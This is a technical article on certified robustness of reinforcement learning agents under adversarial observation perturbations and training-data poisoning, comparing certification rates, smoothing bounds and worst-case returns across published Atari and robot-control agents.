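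$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

Suppose that without an attack, the return reaches some threshold with probability at least $p$. Under any attack within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

The noise makes this possible because an attack can only shift the distribution of the agent's observations, and a small shift leaves most of them about as likely as before. If the agent wins 99 percent of its games without an attack, it wins at least 91 percent under attack when $B = \sigma$ and at least 63 percent when $B = 2\sigma$.

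The proof is difficult because an attacker can react to earlier noise and actions. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst possible environment, such an attacker can do no more damage than one that uses its whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. Wu and colleagues derive similar bounds from noise over whole episodes, but note that these don't hold against an attacker that adapts.

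$B$ has to be $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ to cover an adversary with a budget of $\varepsilon$ at every step of a $T$-step episode. Over 100 steps, that is ten times the budget for a single step, so the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically in about 100 steps. They could guarantee a higher score against every attack than an undefended agent achieved under one practical attack. For full games, they found that the certificates didn't scale with the length of the game.

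Kumar and colleagues use Pong to explain why a guarantee should allow some actions to change. The paddle's movements matter much more when the ball is close and approaching than when it is distant or moving away. Policy smoothing can tolerate mistakes at the less important moments without having to identify them. It also works for continuous actions, for which there is no certification rate. On Mountain Car, where the agent sets a car's acceleration, they bound the probability that the car reaches its destination.

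Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound the average return of smoothed policies by considering every distribution of episodes that an attack might produce. Let $p$ be the distribution of episodes $\tau$ without an attack and $J(\tau)$ the return. They solve

$$\min_q\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[J(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(q\,\|\,p) \le \epsilon_D,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $\epsilon_D$ is large enough to cover every attack within the budget. This problem has a convex form with only two unknown numbers, so a computer can solve it from a sample of returns.

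The guarantee depends on the choice of distance. When $B = \sigma$, an attack can shift the distribution by at most 0.38 in total variation distance. For an agent that wins 99 percent of its games, this bound alone guarantees a win rate of only 61 percent under attack, while the formula of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 91 percent. Mu and colleagues use better-suited distances and report higher certified returns than earlier smoothing methods. Their approach also covers attacks that change the agent's actions directly.

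*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* describes CAROL, which uses a learned model of the environment in place of random noise. CAROL tracks a set containing every state an attack could lead to under the model, and uses that set to compute a lower bound on the return. The guarantee must also allow for errors in the model. On four simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, CAROL's policies had higher certified returns than policies from two earlier robust training methods, and performed about as well under actual attacks.

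*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, extends the method of Mu and colleagues to agents that dislike variable returns. It replaces the average return with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta J(\tau)}\big],$$

where a more negative $\beta$ gives more weight to bad episodes. The derivation assumes that the adversary disturbs only the first observation, an assumption that the result of Kumar and colleagues supports for $\ell_2$ budgets.

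Training with a negative $\beta$ generally raised the certified bounds, even for the ordinary average return, and raised them most at large budgets. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the bounds improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8 because the agent had become too cautious.

A machine-maintenance problem in the same study helps explain the improvement. The agent reads a wear level from 0 to 10 and can repair the machine. A repair deducts 2 points, or 5 once the level reaches 9. The best policy repairs the machine whenever its wear exceeds some threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Wherever the threshold is, states just on either side of it can't be certified, because a small error can push the reading across it. Lowering the threshold therefore moves the uncertified states to wear levels where a missed repair is less likely to lead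 to a 5-point repair.

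## Certification rates and worst-case returns across published agents

Exhaustive search takes too long for full-length games, so comparisons of certification rates with worst-case returns in those games have to estimate the worst case. One estimate is the reward under a PGD attack, though a better attack might lower it further. The other is the greedy worst-case reward (GWC), obtained by taking the lowest-rated action the verifier can't rule out at each step.

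Oikarinen and colleagues list both numbers next to the certification rate for seven Atari agents, with a budget of 1/255 and 20 games per agent. The agents are standard DQN, standard A3C, the convex version of SA-DQN, and four RADIAL agents, which are built on DQN or A3C and trained with either the loss bound or the overlap penalty.

### Seven agents on three games

The measures agree best on BankHeist, a game of robbing banks and escaping the police.

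| Agent on BankHeist | Certification rate | Clean reward | Reward under PGD | GWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, overlap penalty | 0.981 | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 |
| SA-DQN | 0.976 | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,196.5 |
| RADIAL-DQN, loss bound | 0.814 | 1,318.5 | 1,268.5 | 1,232.5 |
| RADIAL-A3C, overlap penalty | 0.718 | 1,036.5 | 975.0 | 851.5 |
| RADIAL-A3C, loss bound | 0.627 | 760.0 | 704.5 | 445.5 |
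| Standard A3C | 0.000 | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard DQN | 0.000 | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0.0 |

On BankHeist, Spearman's rank correlation between the certification rate and GWC is 0.95. This measure compares two orderings of the same items, giving tied items the average of their ranks. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

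Only SA-DQN and the loss-bound RADIAL-DQN rank differently by certification rate than by reward under GWC. SA-DQN keeps 96.7 percent of its clean reward under GWC and the RADIAL agent keeps 93.5 percent, but the RADIAL agent has the higher clean reward. Among agents with a certification rate above zero, the share of clean reward kept gives the same ranking as the certification rate.

Pong gives a correlation of only 0.59.

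| Agent on Pong | Certification rate | Clean reward | Reward under PGD | GWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RADIAL-A3C, loss bound | 0.982 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| RADIAL-DQN, loss bound | 0.950 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 2.45 |
| RADIAL-DQN, overlap penalty | 0.894 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RADIAL-A3C, overlap penalty | 0.755 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Standard A3C | 0.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
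| Standard DQN | 0.000 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

In the third and fifth rows, the agent with a rate of 0.950 has a GWC of 2.45, while the one with a rate of 0.755 has a perfect 21.0. This is weaker evidence of a contradiction than it appears, because the first agent plays Pong badly even when nobody attacks it. Its GWC is 7.45 points below its clean reward, but that drop could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.3 times the combined standard error (3.6 for the clean reward and 4.3 for the GWC).

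The agent with a certification rate of 0.755 is the better evidence. The verifier fails to certify about a quarter of the states this agent visits, yet the agent never loses a point by taking the lowest-rated possible action in those states.

On RoadRunner, in which a bird runs from a coyote, the correlation is 0.90.

| Agent on RoadRunner | Certification rate | Clean reward | Reward under PGD | GWC |
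|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, overlap penalty | 0.994 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |
| RADIAL-A3C, loss bound | 0.932 | 32,545 | 30,930 | 28,050 |
| RADIAL-A3C, overlap penalty | 0.923 | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,885 |
| SA-DQN | 0.602 | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN, loss bound | 0.000 | 40,815 | 4,240 | 0 |
| Standard A3C | 0.000 | 34,420 | 31,040 | 0 |
| Standard DQN | 0.000 | 43,390 | 0 | 0 |

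SA-DQN loses 3 percent of its reward under PGD and all of it under GWC. Either PGD misses a damaging attack, or the loose bounds let GWC's greedy procedure take actions that no adversary could cause. The true worst-case reward could be anywhere between 0 and 44,300.

### Is the greedy worst case a better indicator?

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that GWC is a better indicator of robust performance than the certification rate. They cite Freeway and Pong as examples, where they say SA-DQN has the higher certification rate but RADIAL-DQN has higher GWC and higher reward under PGD attacks.

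Their own table doesn't support this for Pong. SA-DQN and the overlap version of RADIAL-DQN both have a GWC of 21.0 and score 21.0 under PGD at 1/255 and 3/255. They differ only at 5/255, where SA-DQN falls to −19.75 and RADIAL-DQN still scores 21.0. The certification rate ranks them in the wrong order for that attack, and GWC ties them. Both measures use a budget of 1/255, so neither gives any guarantee at 5/255.

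RADIAL's lead also covers a fairly narrow range of budgets. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) tested agents of both types again in *Breaking the Barrier*. At a budget of 0.02, which is almost exactly 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 20.0 and SA-DQN scored −19.4. At 0.03, they scored −20.2 and −21.0.

On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN has the higher GWC, at 33.25 against 30.0. Its clean reward is higher by about the same amount, and the attack at 1/255 doesn't reduce either agent's reward. The difference in GWC therefore reflects RADIAL-DQN's better play, which the clean reward already shows.

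A broader test is to see how well each measure predicts the order of all seven agents under PGD.

| Game | Rate and PGD, 1/255 | GWC and PGD, 1/255 | Rate and PGD, 5/255 | GWC and PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pong | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| RoadRunner | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

GWC does much better on Pong and about equally well on the other two games. The ranks are also least informative on Pong, because four of the seven agents have the maximum score under the smaller attack.

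PGD is itself an imperfect benchmark. Oikarinen and colleagues found that an attack sometimes raised an agent's reward, which they attribute to the attack being designed to change the agent's action rather than to pick a harmful one. GWC has one advantage over the certification rate: it accounts for states the agent never visits in clean runs. The case for GWC therefore rests more on that argument and the small Freeway search than on these tables.

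### Agreement that comes from the method

The certification rate and GWC are correlated partly because both use the same output bounds. If an agent's rate is zero because the bounds are very wide, the greedy procedure can take the lowest-rated action almost everywhere, and the reward drops sharply. In the three tables, all seven entries with a rate of zero have a GWC within one point of the minimum.

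Both certificate-based measures can be misleading. They put standard A3C at the bottom, although it keeps 99 percent of its BankHeist reward and 90 percent of its RoadRunner reward under PGD. It would rank there whether the agent is weak or its network is merely hard to verify.

Excluding agents with a certification rate of zero, the correlation between certification rate and GWC is 0.90 on BankHeist (five agents), 0.80 on RoadRunner (four agents) and −0.22 on Pong (five agents). The RoadRunner result is weak evidence, because two random orderings of four items have a correlation of at least 0.80 one time in six. For BankHeist, two random orderings of five items have a correlation of at least 0.90 about 4 percent of the time.

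The BankHeist correlation is also sensitive to small measurement differences. Using Zhang and colleagues' slightly higher rate for SA-DQN lowers it from 0.95 to 0.88 across all seven agents.

The agents are also related. Oikarinen and colleagues made their RADIAL-DQN agents by further training the standard DQN in the same table, and did the same with A3C. Each row describes one trained network, so the error margins reflect chance variation between games but not between training runs. Training again with the same method could give different results.

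### Evidence from smoothing whole episodes

In Wu and colleagues' comparison of nine training methods, the two measures depend less on each other, although CROP-LoRE, which certifies the returns, still relies on the certified radii. RADIAL had the largest certified radii and the highest certified returns on Freeway, and the convex version of SA-DQN had both on Pong.

They also calculated a second kind of bound that doesn't use the radii. They added noise to every observation in an episode, recorded the returns of many such episodes, and derived a limit on how far an attack can lower the median return. RADIAL again led on Freeway. On Pong, the two versions of SA-DQN led, each at a different noise level.

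This is better evidence that agents that are steadier at single states tend to have better worst-case returns. However, both bounds depend on how an agent performs under Gaussian noise, so an agent that performs well under noise has an advantage on both. Wu and colleagues also found agents that earned the same reward under attack but had very different certified returns.

### Agents with rates close to 1

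Nie and colleagues added SortRL and WocaR-DQN to the comparison. They list the certification rate and rewards under PGD, but not GWC. Only the rows for these two methods contain new data.

At 1/255, the budget used to compute the certification rate, the best agents differ little in how much reward they lose to the attack. No agent in the table with a rate above 0.95 loses more than 0.3 percent of its clean reward. The differences are larger at 5/255.

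| Agent | BankHeist: rate | BankHeist: reward at 5/255 | Pong: rate | Pong: reward at 5/255 | RoadRunner: rate | RoadRunner: reward at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortRL | 0.997 | 1,317.8 | 1.000 | 21.0 | 1.000 | 40,905 |
| RADIAL-DQN, overlap penalty | 0.981 | 1,182.5 | 0.894 | 21.0 | 0.994 | 23,820 |
| SA-DQN | 0.976 | 1,130.0 | 1.000 | −19.75 | 0.602 | 3,350 |
| WocaR-DQN | 0.968 | 1,094.0 | 0.59 | −20.7 | 0.984 | 3,490 |
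| RADIAL-A3C, overlap penalty | 0.718 | 712.0 | 0.755 | 21.0 | 0.923 | 31,545 |

On BankHeist, the five agents rank in the same order by certification rate at the small budget as by reward under the large attack. A second SortRL agent, with a rate of 0.999 and a reward of 1,341.1, ranks above all five on both measures.

Pong is an exception to this pattern. SortRL and SA-DQN both have a certification rate of 1.000 on Pong, but under an attack of 5/255 one wins every point and the other loses almost every point. The rate at a given budget measures how many actions are certified at that budget, but not the margin by which they exceed it, which matters when the attack is larger.

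On RoadRunner, the ranking of algorithms also reverses. WocaR-DQN has a higher certification rate at 1/255 than RADIAL-A3C (0.984 versus 0.923), but under the larger attack at 5/255 it keeps 8 percent of its clean reward, while RADIAL-A3C keeps 91 percent.

### Smoothed agents that don't play well

Sun and colleagues studied agents that average over random noise and found that adding noise to an existing agent at test time, as earlier smoothing work did, can ruin its play. Their alternative for discrete actions, S-DQN, puts a second network in front of the Q-network and trains it to remove the noise. S-DQN then takes a vote over the actions chosen for 100 noisy copies of the observation, and the certified radius depends on the vote shares of the top two actions.

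They report a certified radius for each agent instead of a certification rate. The attack in the table is a version of PGD that accounts for the smoothing noise, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The last column is a certified bound on the score for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.005 per step.

| Smoothed agent on Pong | Certified radius | Clean reward | Reward under attack | Certified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
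| S-DQN, built on RADIAL-DQN | 0.1044 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 18 |
| S-DQN, built on standard DQN | 0.0619 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 14 |
| SA-DQN with noise added at test time | 0.0615 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21 |
| S-DQN with adversarial training | 0.0502 | 20.6 | 1.6 | 11 |
| RADIAL-DQN with noise added at test time | 0.0000 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21 |
| Standard DQN with noise added at test time | 0.0000 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −21 |

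The second and third agents have almost the same radius, but one nearly always wins while the other, SA-DQN, loses every point even without an attack. The noise apparently causes SA-DQN to make bad choices very consistently. The three S-DQN agents all play well, and ranking them by radius gives the same order as ranking them by performance under attack or by certified reward.

The attack's budget is far larger than the radii cover. For an 84 by 84 image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1044 covers an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only 0.0012, about one-fortieth of the attack's. So the matching order is an observed pattern and doesn't follow from the certificates.

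On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN with noise added at test time has a certified radius of 0.0000, yet it scores 22.2 both without an attack and at all five PGD budgets. Three other noisy agents have the same clean score, with the same error of 2.2. All four may be repeating one action, as the loss-bound RADIAL-DQN may do on this game. The zero radius probably comes from the sampling correction, which is large with only 100 noisy copies.

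On RoadRunner, the certified rewards at the smallest budget rank the three agents in the same order as their radii. At the highest budget, the S-DQN built on RADIAL has the lowest certified reward, 14,001 against 18,001 and 19,100, despite having the largest radius. The highest-budget rewards are weak evidence, though, because Sun and colleagues ran only 1,000 episodes per agent. That is enough at the smallest budget, but if the certified rewards bound the median, the formula at the highest budget requires a percentile below one in a million. The rewards at that budget probably reflect each agent's single worst run.

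In the study, reward under attack also depended heavily on which attack was used. On Freeway, the S-DQN built on a standard DQN scored 32.0 under ordinary PGD and 6.6 under the version that accounts for the noise. On RoadRunner, the same change of attack lowered its reward from 17,740 to 0. Ordinary PGD alone would therefore have greatly overstated this agent's worst-case reward.

### Twelve robot controllers

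The same study covers a larger set of agents for continuous control. S-PPO trains a policy with noise and uses the median action over noisy copies of the input. Certification rates aren't defined for continuous actions, so Sun and colleagues calculate an *action divergence* instead. They bound the range within which an attack can move the action, divide the width of that range by twice the attack budget, and average the result over states. A lower value means a steadier agent.

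They report it for twelve smoothed controllers of two simulated robots, Walker and Hopper, along with certified returns and the returns under four attacks, two of which use a trained adversary. Because results vary a lot between training runs, they trained each agent 15 times and reported the median one, which avoids one weakness of the Atari tables.

The correlations below use each agent's certified return at a per-step budget of 0.01 and its lowest return under any of the four attacks. A positive number in the first two rows means steadier agents tended to have higher returns.

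| Measures compared | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness and certified return | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Steadiness and return under the worst attack | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Certified return and return under the worst attack | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The two certificate-based measures agree well on both robots. The steadiness of an agent's actions predicts its return under actual attacks fairly well on Walker but not on Hopper. The Hopper agent with the highest return under its worst attack, S-PPO trained with a learned adversary, scored 1,752 despite an action divergence of 8.96. An S-PPO agent trained with WocaR had a divergence of only 0.78 but a return of 1,053.

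A possible explanation is that training against an adversary teaches a controller to recover from wrong actions, while training for steadiness teaches it to avoid them. An average over single actions measures only how well it avoids them. The certified return does better than steadiness on both robots, as expected of a measure that covers whole episodes.

### Widening the gap on purpose

The comparisons so far leave the agents unchanged. *CAMP in the Odyssey* comes closer to an experiment because it changes per-state robustness through training and measures the resulting return. CAMP enlarges the certified radii by penalizing small gaps between the best and second-best Q-values. The baseline agents train with the same noise but without the penalty.

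The certified expected return went up in all five environments. The largest gain was in a version of CartPole in which the agent sees five frames at once, where the return doubled. The gains on the Atari games were smaller. On the simulated highway, PGD attacks sharply lowered the returns of the baseline agents but did not affect those of CAMP agents trained with noise.

This supports a causal link between steadier actions and better worst-case returns. But other changes could also explain the improvement, because CAMP makes the agent imitate a second network and, on Atari, adds a million training steps to the baseline's ten million.

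The study reports the smallest Q-value gap that each CartPole agent had in 10,000 games, but no certification rate. The smallest gap was always zero for the baseline agents and never more than about 0.0002 for CAMP. Every agent, including those with high certified returns, therefore passed through at least one state where almost any error might have changed its action.

The smallest gap is also a poor predictor of the certified return. With the strongest noise on single-frame CartPole, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 4 cut the smallest gap by a factor of more than 800, yet the certified return generally stayed about the same across penalty weights. One bad state in 10,000 games can determine the smallest gap while barely affecting an average return.

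*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* also certifies returns without a per-state rate, so it can't add to the comparison.

### Poisoned training data

Related work compares the same two kinds of certificate for an adversary who corrupts the training data. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The adversary may change up to $K$ of them but cannot alter the agent's observations after training.

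COPA certifies agents in this setting by dividing the recorded episodes into groups, training a separate policy on each, and having the policies vote on each action. Suppose 40 of 50 policies vote to move left and 10 vote to move right. Each changed episode can corrupt only one policy, so even if 14 changes each switch a vote from left to right, left still wins by 26 to 24. The *stability ratio* is the share of time steps at which the action provably stays the same under $K$ changes. It corresponds to the certification rate, except that $K$ counts changed episodes instead of measuring the size of an observation error.

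COPA also calculates a lower bound on the return by searching all the possible actions, much as CROP-LoRE does. An adversary who falsifies observations can choose a new error at every step, but one who poisons the training data has to commit to a single set of changes before the agent acts. COPA's search combines wrong actions from different steps even if no single set of changes could cause them all, which is another reason its bound can be lower than the true worst-case return.

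The two certificates mostly give the same ranking. QR-DQN and C51, two newer learning algorithms, usually beat DQN on both. Freeway is also more robust on both than the other two environments, the highway task and Breakout.

Stability ratio and certified return do not always favor the same voting rule. COPA can count votes for the current state alone, over a fixed number of recent states, or over a number that it chooses at each step. The third rule has the highest stability ratio on Freeway in most cases, but its certified return is sometimes lower than that of the second. This may be because the bound on possible actions is looser for the third rule, or because the adversary can manipulate how many states the rule counts.

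*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports both scores for DQN and C51 on Freeway and Breakout. It covers changes to whole recorded episodes and to single recorded steps. Like COPA, it compares averages for whole agents.

### Differences between agents and differences between episodes

None of these studies takes one agent, calculates a rate for each of its episodes, and checks whether the episodes with lower rates are the ones that fail under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues come closest with their Freeway search, but they vary the budget and average over episodes.

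We can't answer that question by comparing agents, because the relation within an agent can be the opposite of the relation across agents. Suppose drivers A and B each do half their driving on quiet roads and half on busy ones.

| Driver and road | Certification rate | Drives that fail under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A, quiet | 0.96 | 5% |
| A, busy | 0.99 | 15% |
| B, quiet | 0.88 | 30% |
| B, busy | 0.92 | 50% |

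Driver A has the higher average certification rate, 0.975 against 0.90, and fails less often, on 10 percent of drives against 40 percent. But for each driver, the drives with the higher rate fail more, so a high rate on a particular drive is not a sign of safety. This could happen if the uncertified states on quiet roads are mostly harmless near-ties between actions, while a mistake on a busy road causes a crash.

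The missing experiment would be straightforward in a simulator. For each of several hundred starting seeds, researchers would run the agent without an attack, count its uncertified states, and then attack it from the same start with the same chance events. Some attacks should aim for harmful actions rather than just any change of action. For short episodes, an exhaustive search could replace the attacks.

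## Where uncertified states lie along an episode

Wu and colleagues plot the certified radius of their smoothed agents at every time step, averaged over ten episodes, for Pong, Freeway, CartPole and the simulated highway. The plots show where in an episode actions are hard to certify.

### Radii during a game of Pong

On Pong, the radius rises and falls in a regular cycle for every training method they plotted. To explain the cycle, they matched the radii to game frames from two 80-frame stretches. The agent wins a point in each.

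| What the ball is doing | Certified radius | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flying toward the opponent after the serve | Low | The agent has nothing critical to do |
| Coming back off the opponent's paddle | Rises gradually | The agent is getting into position |
| Approaching the agent's paddle, then bouncing off it | Rises rapidly | Every move affects whether the agent hits the ball |
| Leaving the screen after the opponent misses | Drops sharply | There is no ball to react to |

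In this record, the states hardest to certify are those where moving the paddle makes little difference. A budget just above the lowest values in the cycle could therefore lower the certification rate a lot without putting many points at risk.

This pattern follows partly from the method, because the radius depends on the gap between the two highest smoothed Q-values. When those values are near the middle of their range, the formula is approximately

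$$r \approx 1.25\,\sigma \times \frac{\text{gap}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, a noise level that suits Pong, a gap of 1 percent of the range gives a radius of about 0.0001. A smoothed agent therefore can't get a large certified radius at a near-tie, even if no small error could change its action. A verifier that bounds the network's outputs, however, can certify a near-tie if the two values rise and fall together.

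The matched frames leave out the points that the agent loses, so they can't show whether a low radius tends to come before a loss. For CartPole and the highway, Wu and colleagues compare training methods but don't describe which pole positions or traffic situations have low radii, or whether collisions follow. Averaging over episodes can also hide where the radius drops. If it drops whenever the car overtakes, but overtaking happens at a different step in each drive, the average curve will be nearly flat.

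### Two opposed predictions

There are good reasons to expect uncertified states far from hazards, and equally good reasons to expect them close by.

The *near-tie prediction* is that uncertified states occur mostly where the choice of action hardly matters, because a small error can reverse the order of two actions of nearly equal value. An extreme case is a car in the leftmost lane of a simulator that ignores any attempt to move further left. "Move left" and "do nothing" have the same effect there, so the agent may be uncertified the whole time it is in that lane, at no risk.

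The *boundary prediction* is that uncertified states cluster near hazards, because the right action there can change over a short distance. For example, a car twelve meters behind a truck may still have room to move left, but at eleven meters it has to brake, so a small error in the measured distance can cause a crash.

In both cases, the error needed to change the action is about $g/k$, where $g$ is the gap between the best two actions and $k$ is the rate at which that gap changes as the observation changes.

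| Situation | Gap $g$ | Change in gap per meter, $k$ | Error needed | Loss from the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.5 m | 0.5 points |
| Behind the truck | 20 points | 40 points | 0.5 m | 20 points |

The two states have the same radius, but the penalty for a wrong action is 40 times as large behind the truck. A small radius can come from a small gap or a steep change, and the radius alone doesn't distinguish them.

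*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) contains a theorem about where such states can lie for an agent that acts on the exact optimal values $Q^*$. An error of size $\varepsilon$ can change this agent's action only if the state is within $\varepsilon$ of a point where the best actions tie, or where $Q^*$ jumps and the best action changes. Jumps can occur at hazards, where moving the car by a centimeter can make the difference between hitting the truck and missing it.

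Where the values don't jump, a single wrong action can lose at most $k\varepsilon$ in value. The wrong action is the best one at the false observation, and moving to the true state changes the gap between action values by at most $k\varepsilon$. An agent with exact values can therefore lose much value from a single mistake only where values change steeply or jump.

The same paper argues that vulnerable states are rare in complex tasks, with a volume of about $\varepsilon^d$ in a state space of $d$ dimensions. That estimate assumes ties occur only at isolated points. A tie between two actions imposes a single equation on the state, so ties usually form a surface, and the volume of states near a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. An agent can also visit these states often even if their volume is small. For example, a robot that starts every run halfway between two equally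 good routes is near a tie in every episode.

Trained networks only approximate $Q^*$, and their errors mean that uncertified states can occur anywhere. A second theorem in the paper describes an environment in which a network with an arbitrarily small average error chooses the right action almost everywhere, yet every state has an observation within the budget that makes it choose a wrong one. For example, suppose a robot's network is wrong in a band 1 millimeter wide every 10 centimeters along a corridor. The robot chooses correctly at 99 percent of positions, but an adversary with a budget of 5 centimeters can always show it a position inside one of the bands. Its certification rate is therefore 0, and neither prediction applies to such an agent.

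### Mapping unsafe inputs

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) mapped vulnerable inputs directly. They trained thousands of agents on a grid game and a robot navigation task. Their tool divides the input space into boxes and bounds the network's output over each one. It keeps splitting a box until it can prove the whole box safe or unsafe, or until the box reaches a minimum size. The *adversarial rate* is the percentage of the input space that the unsafe boxes cover.

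Researchers found that unsafe inputs can be concentrated in small regions, which ordinary testing is likely to miss, and that even a few such inputs can greatly affect safety. These regions also moved unpredictably during training, so a map of one version of an agent may not apply to a later one.

This supports the idea that a few vulnerable states can matter a great deal. It can't show which prediction is right more often, because the tool looks for inputs that violate a given requirement, and a harmless near-tie may not violate it. The adversarial rate also weights inputs by volume, while a certification rate weights states by how often the agent visits them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot the certified radius of visited states against their distance from failure.

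### An obstacle dead ahead

A car driving straight at an obstacle tests both predictions, because passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, but continuing straight ahead causes a crash.

De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, trained a DQN on this problem. The vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1, and the network selects one of five sideways speeds from −1 to 1. The target is on the center line, behind the obstacle. The reward is symmetric about that line, so the network learned to steer left when the vehicle is left of the line and right when it is right of the line.

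They then added noise of size 0.1 to the measured sideways position. Vehicles that started 0.15 to either side of the center line passed the obstacle, while one that started on the line crashed into it.

Each prediction is half right here. States near the center line are vulnerable because left and right are nearly tied, consistent with the near-tie prediction. But the boundary prediction is right about their location, directly in front of the hazard. One wrong turn far from the hazard does no harm, because the vehicle can pass on the other side.

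### How harmless changes lead to a crash

In a simplified version, an adversary with a budget of 0.1 reverses the car's steering at every step. The car starts 0.05 to the left of the center line, 10 steps from an obstacle that extends 0.3 to each side of the line. At each step the car moves 0.1 left or right, and its policy is always to steer away from the line.

Without an attack, the car moves left and is 0.15 from the line after one step. The adversary can no longer make the car appear to be on the other side, so every state after the first is certified. With 1 of the 10 states uncertified, the certification rate is 0.9.

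The adversary first makes the car appear to be just right of the line. The car steers right and ends up 0.05 to the right. The adversary then makes it appear to be on the left, and the car steers back. After seven such changes, the car is still only 0.05 from the line and has three steps left, just enough to get 0.35 away and pass the obstacle. An eighth change leaves two steps, which is too few to avoid the crash.

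If the car earns 1 point for passing the obstacle and 0 for hitting it, the first seven changes each have an action gap of 0 and the eighth has a gap of 1. This agrees with the identity that the lost return is the sum of the action gaps along the attacked run. The first seven changes don't reduce the return themselves, but they bring the car to a state, never reached in the clean run, where one more change makes it hit the obstacle.

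The ordinary action gap misses the danger because it assumes that the attack stops after the current step. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, define a *worst-attack action value*, which assumes that the attack continues:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a' \in A_\varepsilon(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $A_\varepsilon(s')$ is the set of actions the adversary can cause in the next state. At the car's first step, steering left has a worst-attack value of 1, because it takes the car out of the adversary's reach. Steering right has a value of 0, because the adversary can keep reversing the steering until the car crashes. The gap is therefore 1 from the start, seven steps before the ordinary gap shows any danger.

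Liang and colleagues train a second network to estimate these values instead of searching every sequence of actions. They use output bounds to find the possible actions, so the exact solution of the equation is a lower bound, like AWC. However, the network's estimate of that solution can be wrong.

Simulations with more freedom of movement show similar behavior. *MultiHyRL* (De Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train a vehicle that controls its own speed and direction and sees nearby obstacles from above. Position noise of size 0.1 made the vehicle alternate between left and right until it got stuck in front of an obstacle. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), collisions in simulated traffic came after several attacked steps. The study records how far each attack shifts the agent's action, but not which step made the collision unavoidable, so some of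 the attacked steps may have been irrelevant to the collision.

### Why the boundary can't disappear

A policy that steers left in some positions and right in others has to switch somewhere. Training can move the switching point but can't make the states right next to it certifiable. The same is true of the repair threshold in the machine-maintenance problem.

An obstacle limits how far the line between going left and going right can move. A car about to hit the obstacle's left corner has to go left, and one about to hit its right corner has to go right, so the line must end somewhere on the front of the obstacle. An agent that passes on the left whenever it has room will shift the line toward the right corner. Fewer drives may then come near the line, but some vulnerable states will remain next to the obstacle.

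A related theorem applies to continuous steering. Elamvazhuthi (2026) explains in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* that no smooth steering rule can reliably bring a vehicle to its target from every starting point in a bounded region with obstacles. Elamvazhuthi avoids this limit by adding random noise to the motion, which can dislodge a vehicle that would otherwise get stuck.

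De Priester and colleagues solve the problem in both studies by giving the agent a small memory. They divide the space into two overlapping regions and train a separate policy for each, so that one always passes on the left and the other on the right. A stored variable records which policy is in use and changes only when the vehicle appears to leave that policy's region, a delay in switching called *hysteresis*.

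In the simplified example, suppose the region for passing on the left extends 0.2 to the right of the center line. A car 0.05 to the left of the line can appear to be at most 0.05 to the right of it. That is still inside the region, so the car keeps steering left and passes the obstacle.

Because this agent has a memory, a verifier has to prove that neither the action nor the stored variable can change. The argument about fully certified episodes then applies, with the stored variable treated as part of the state.

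### How training moves uncertified states

Robust training methods differ in which near-ties they try to remove. RADIAL's overlap penalty, from Oikarinen and colleagues, multiplies the overlap between two actions' output bounds by the difference in their values:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{y} Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\,\max\big\{0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big\}\Big].$$

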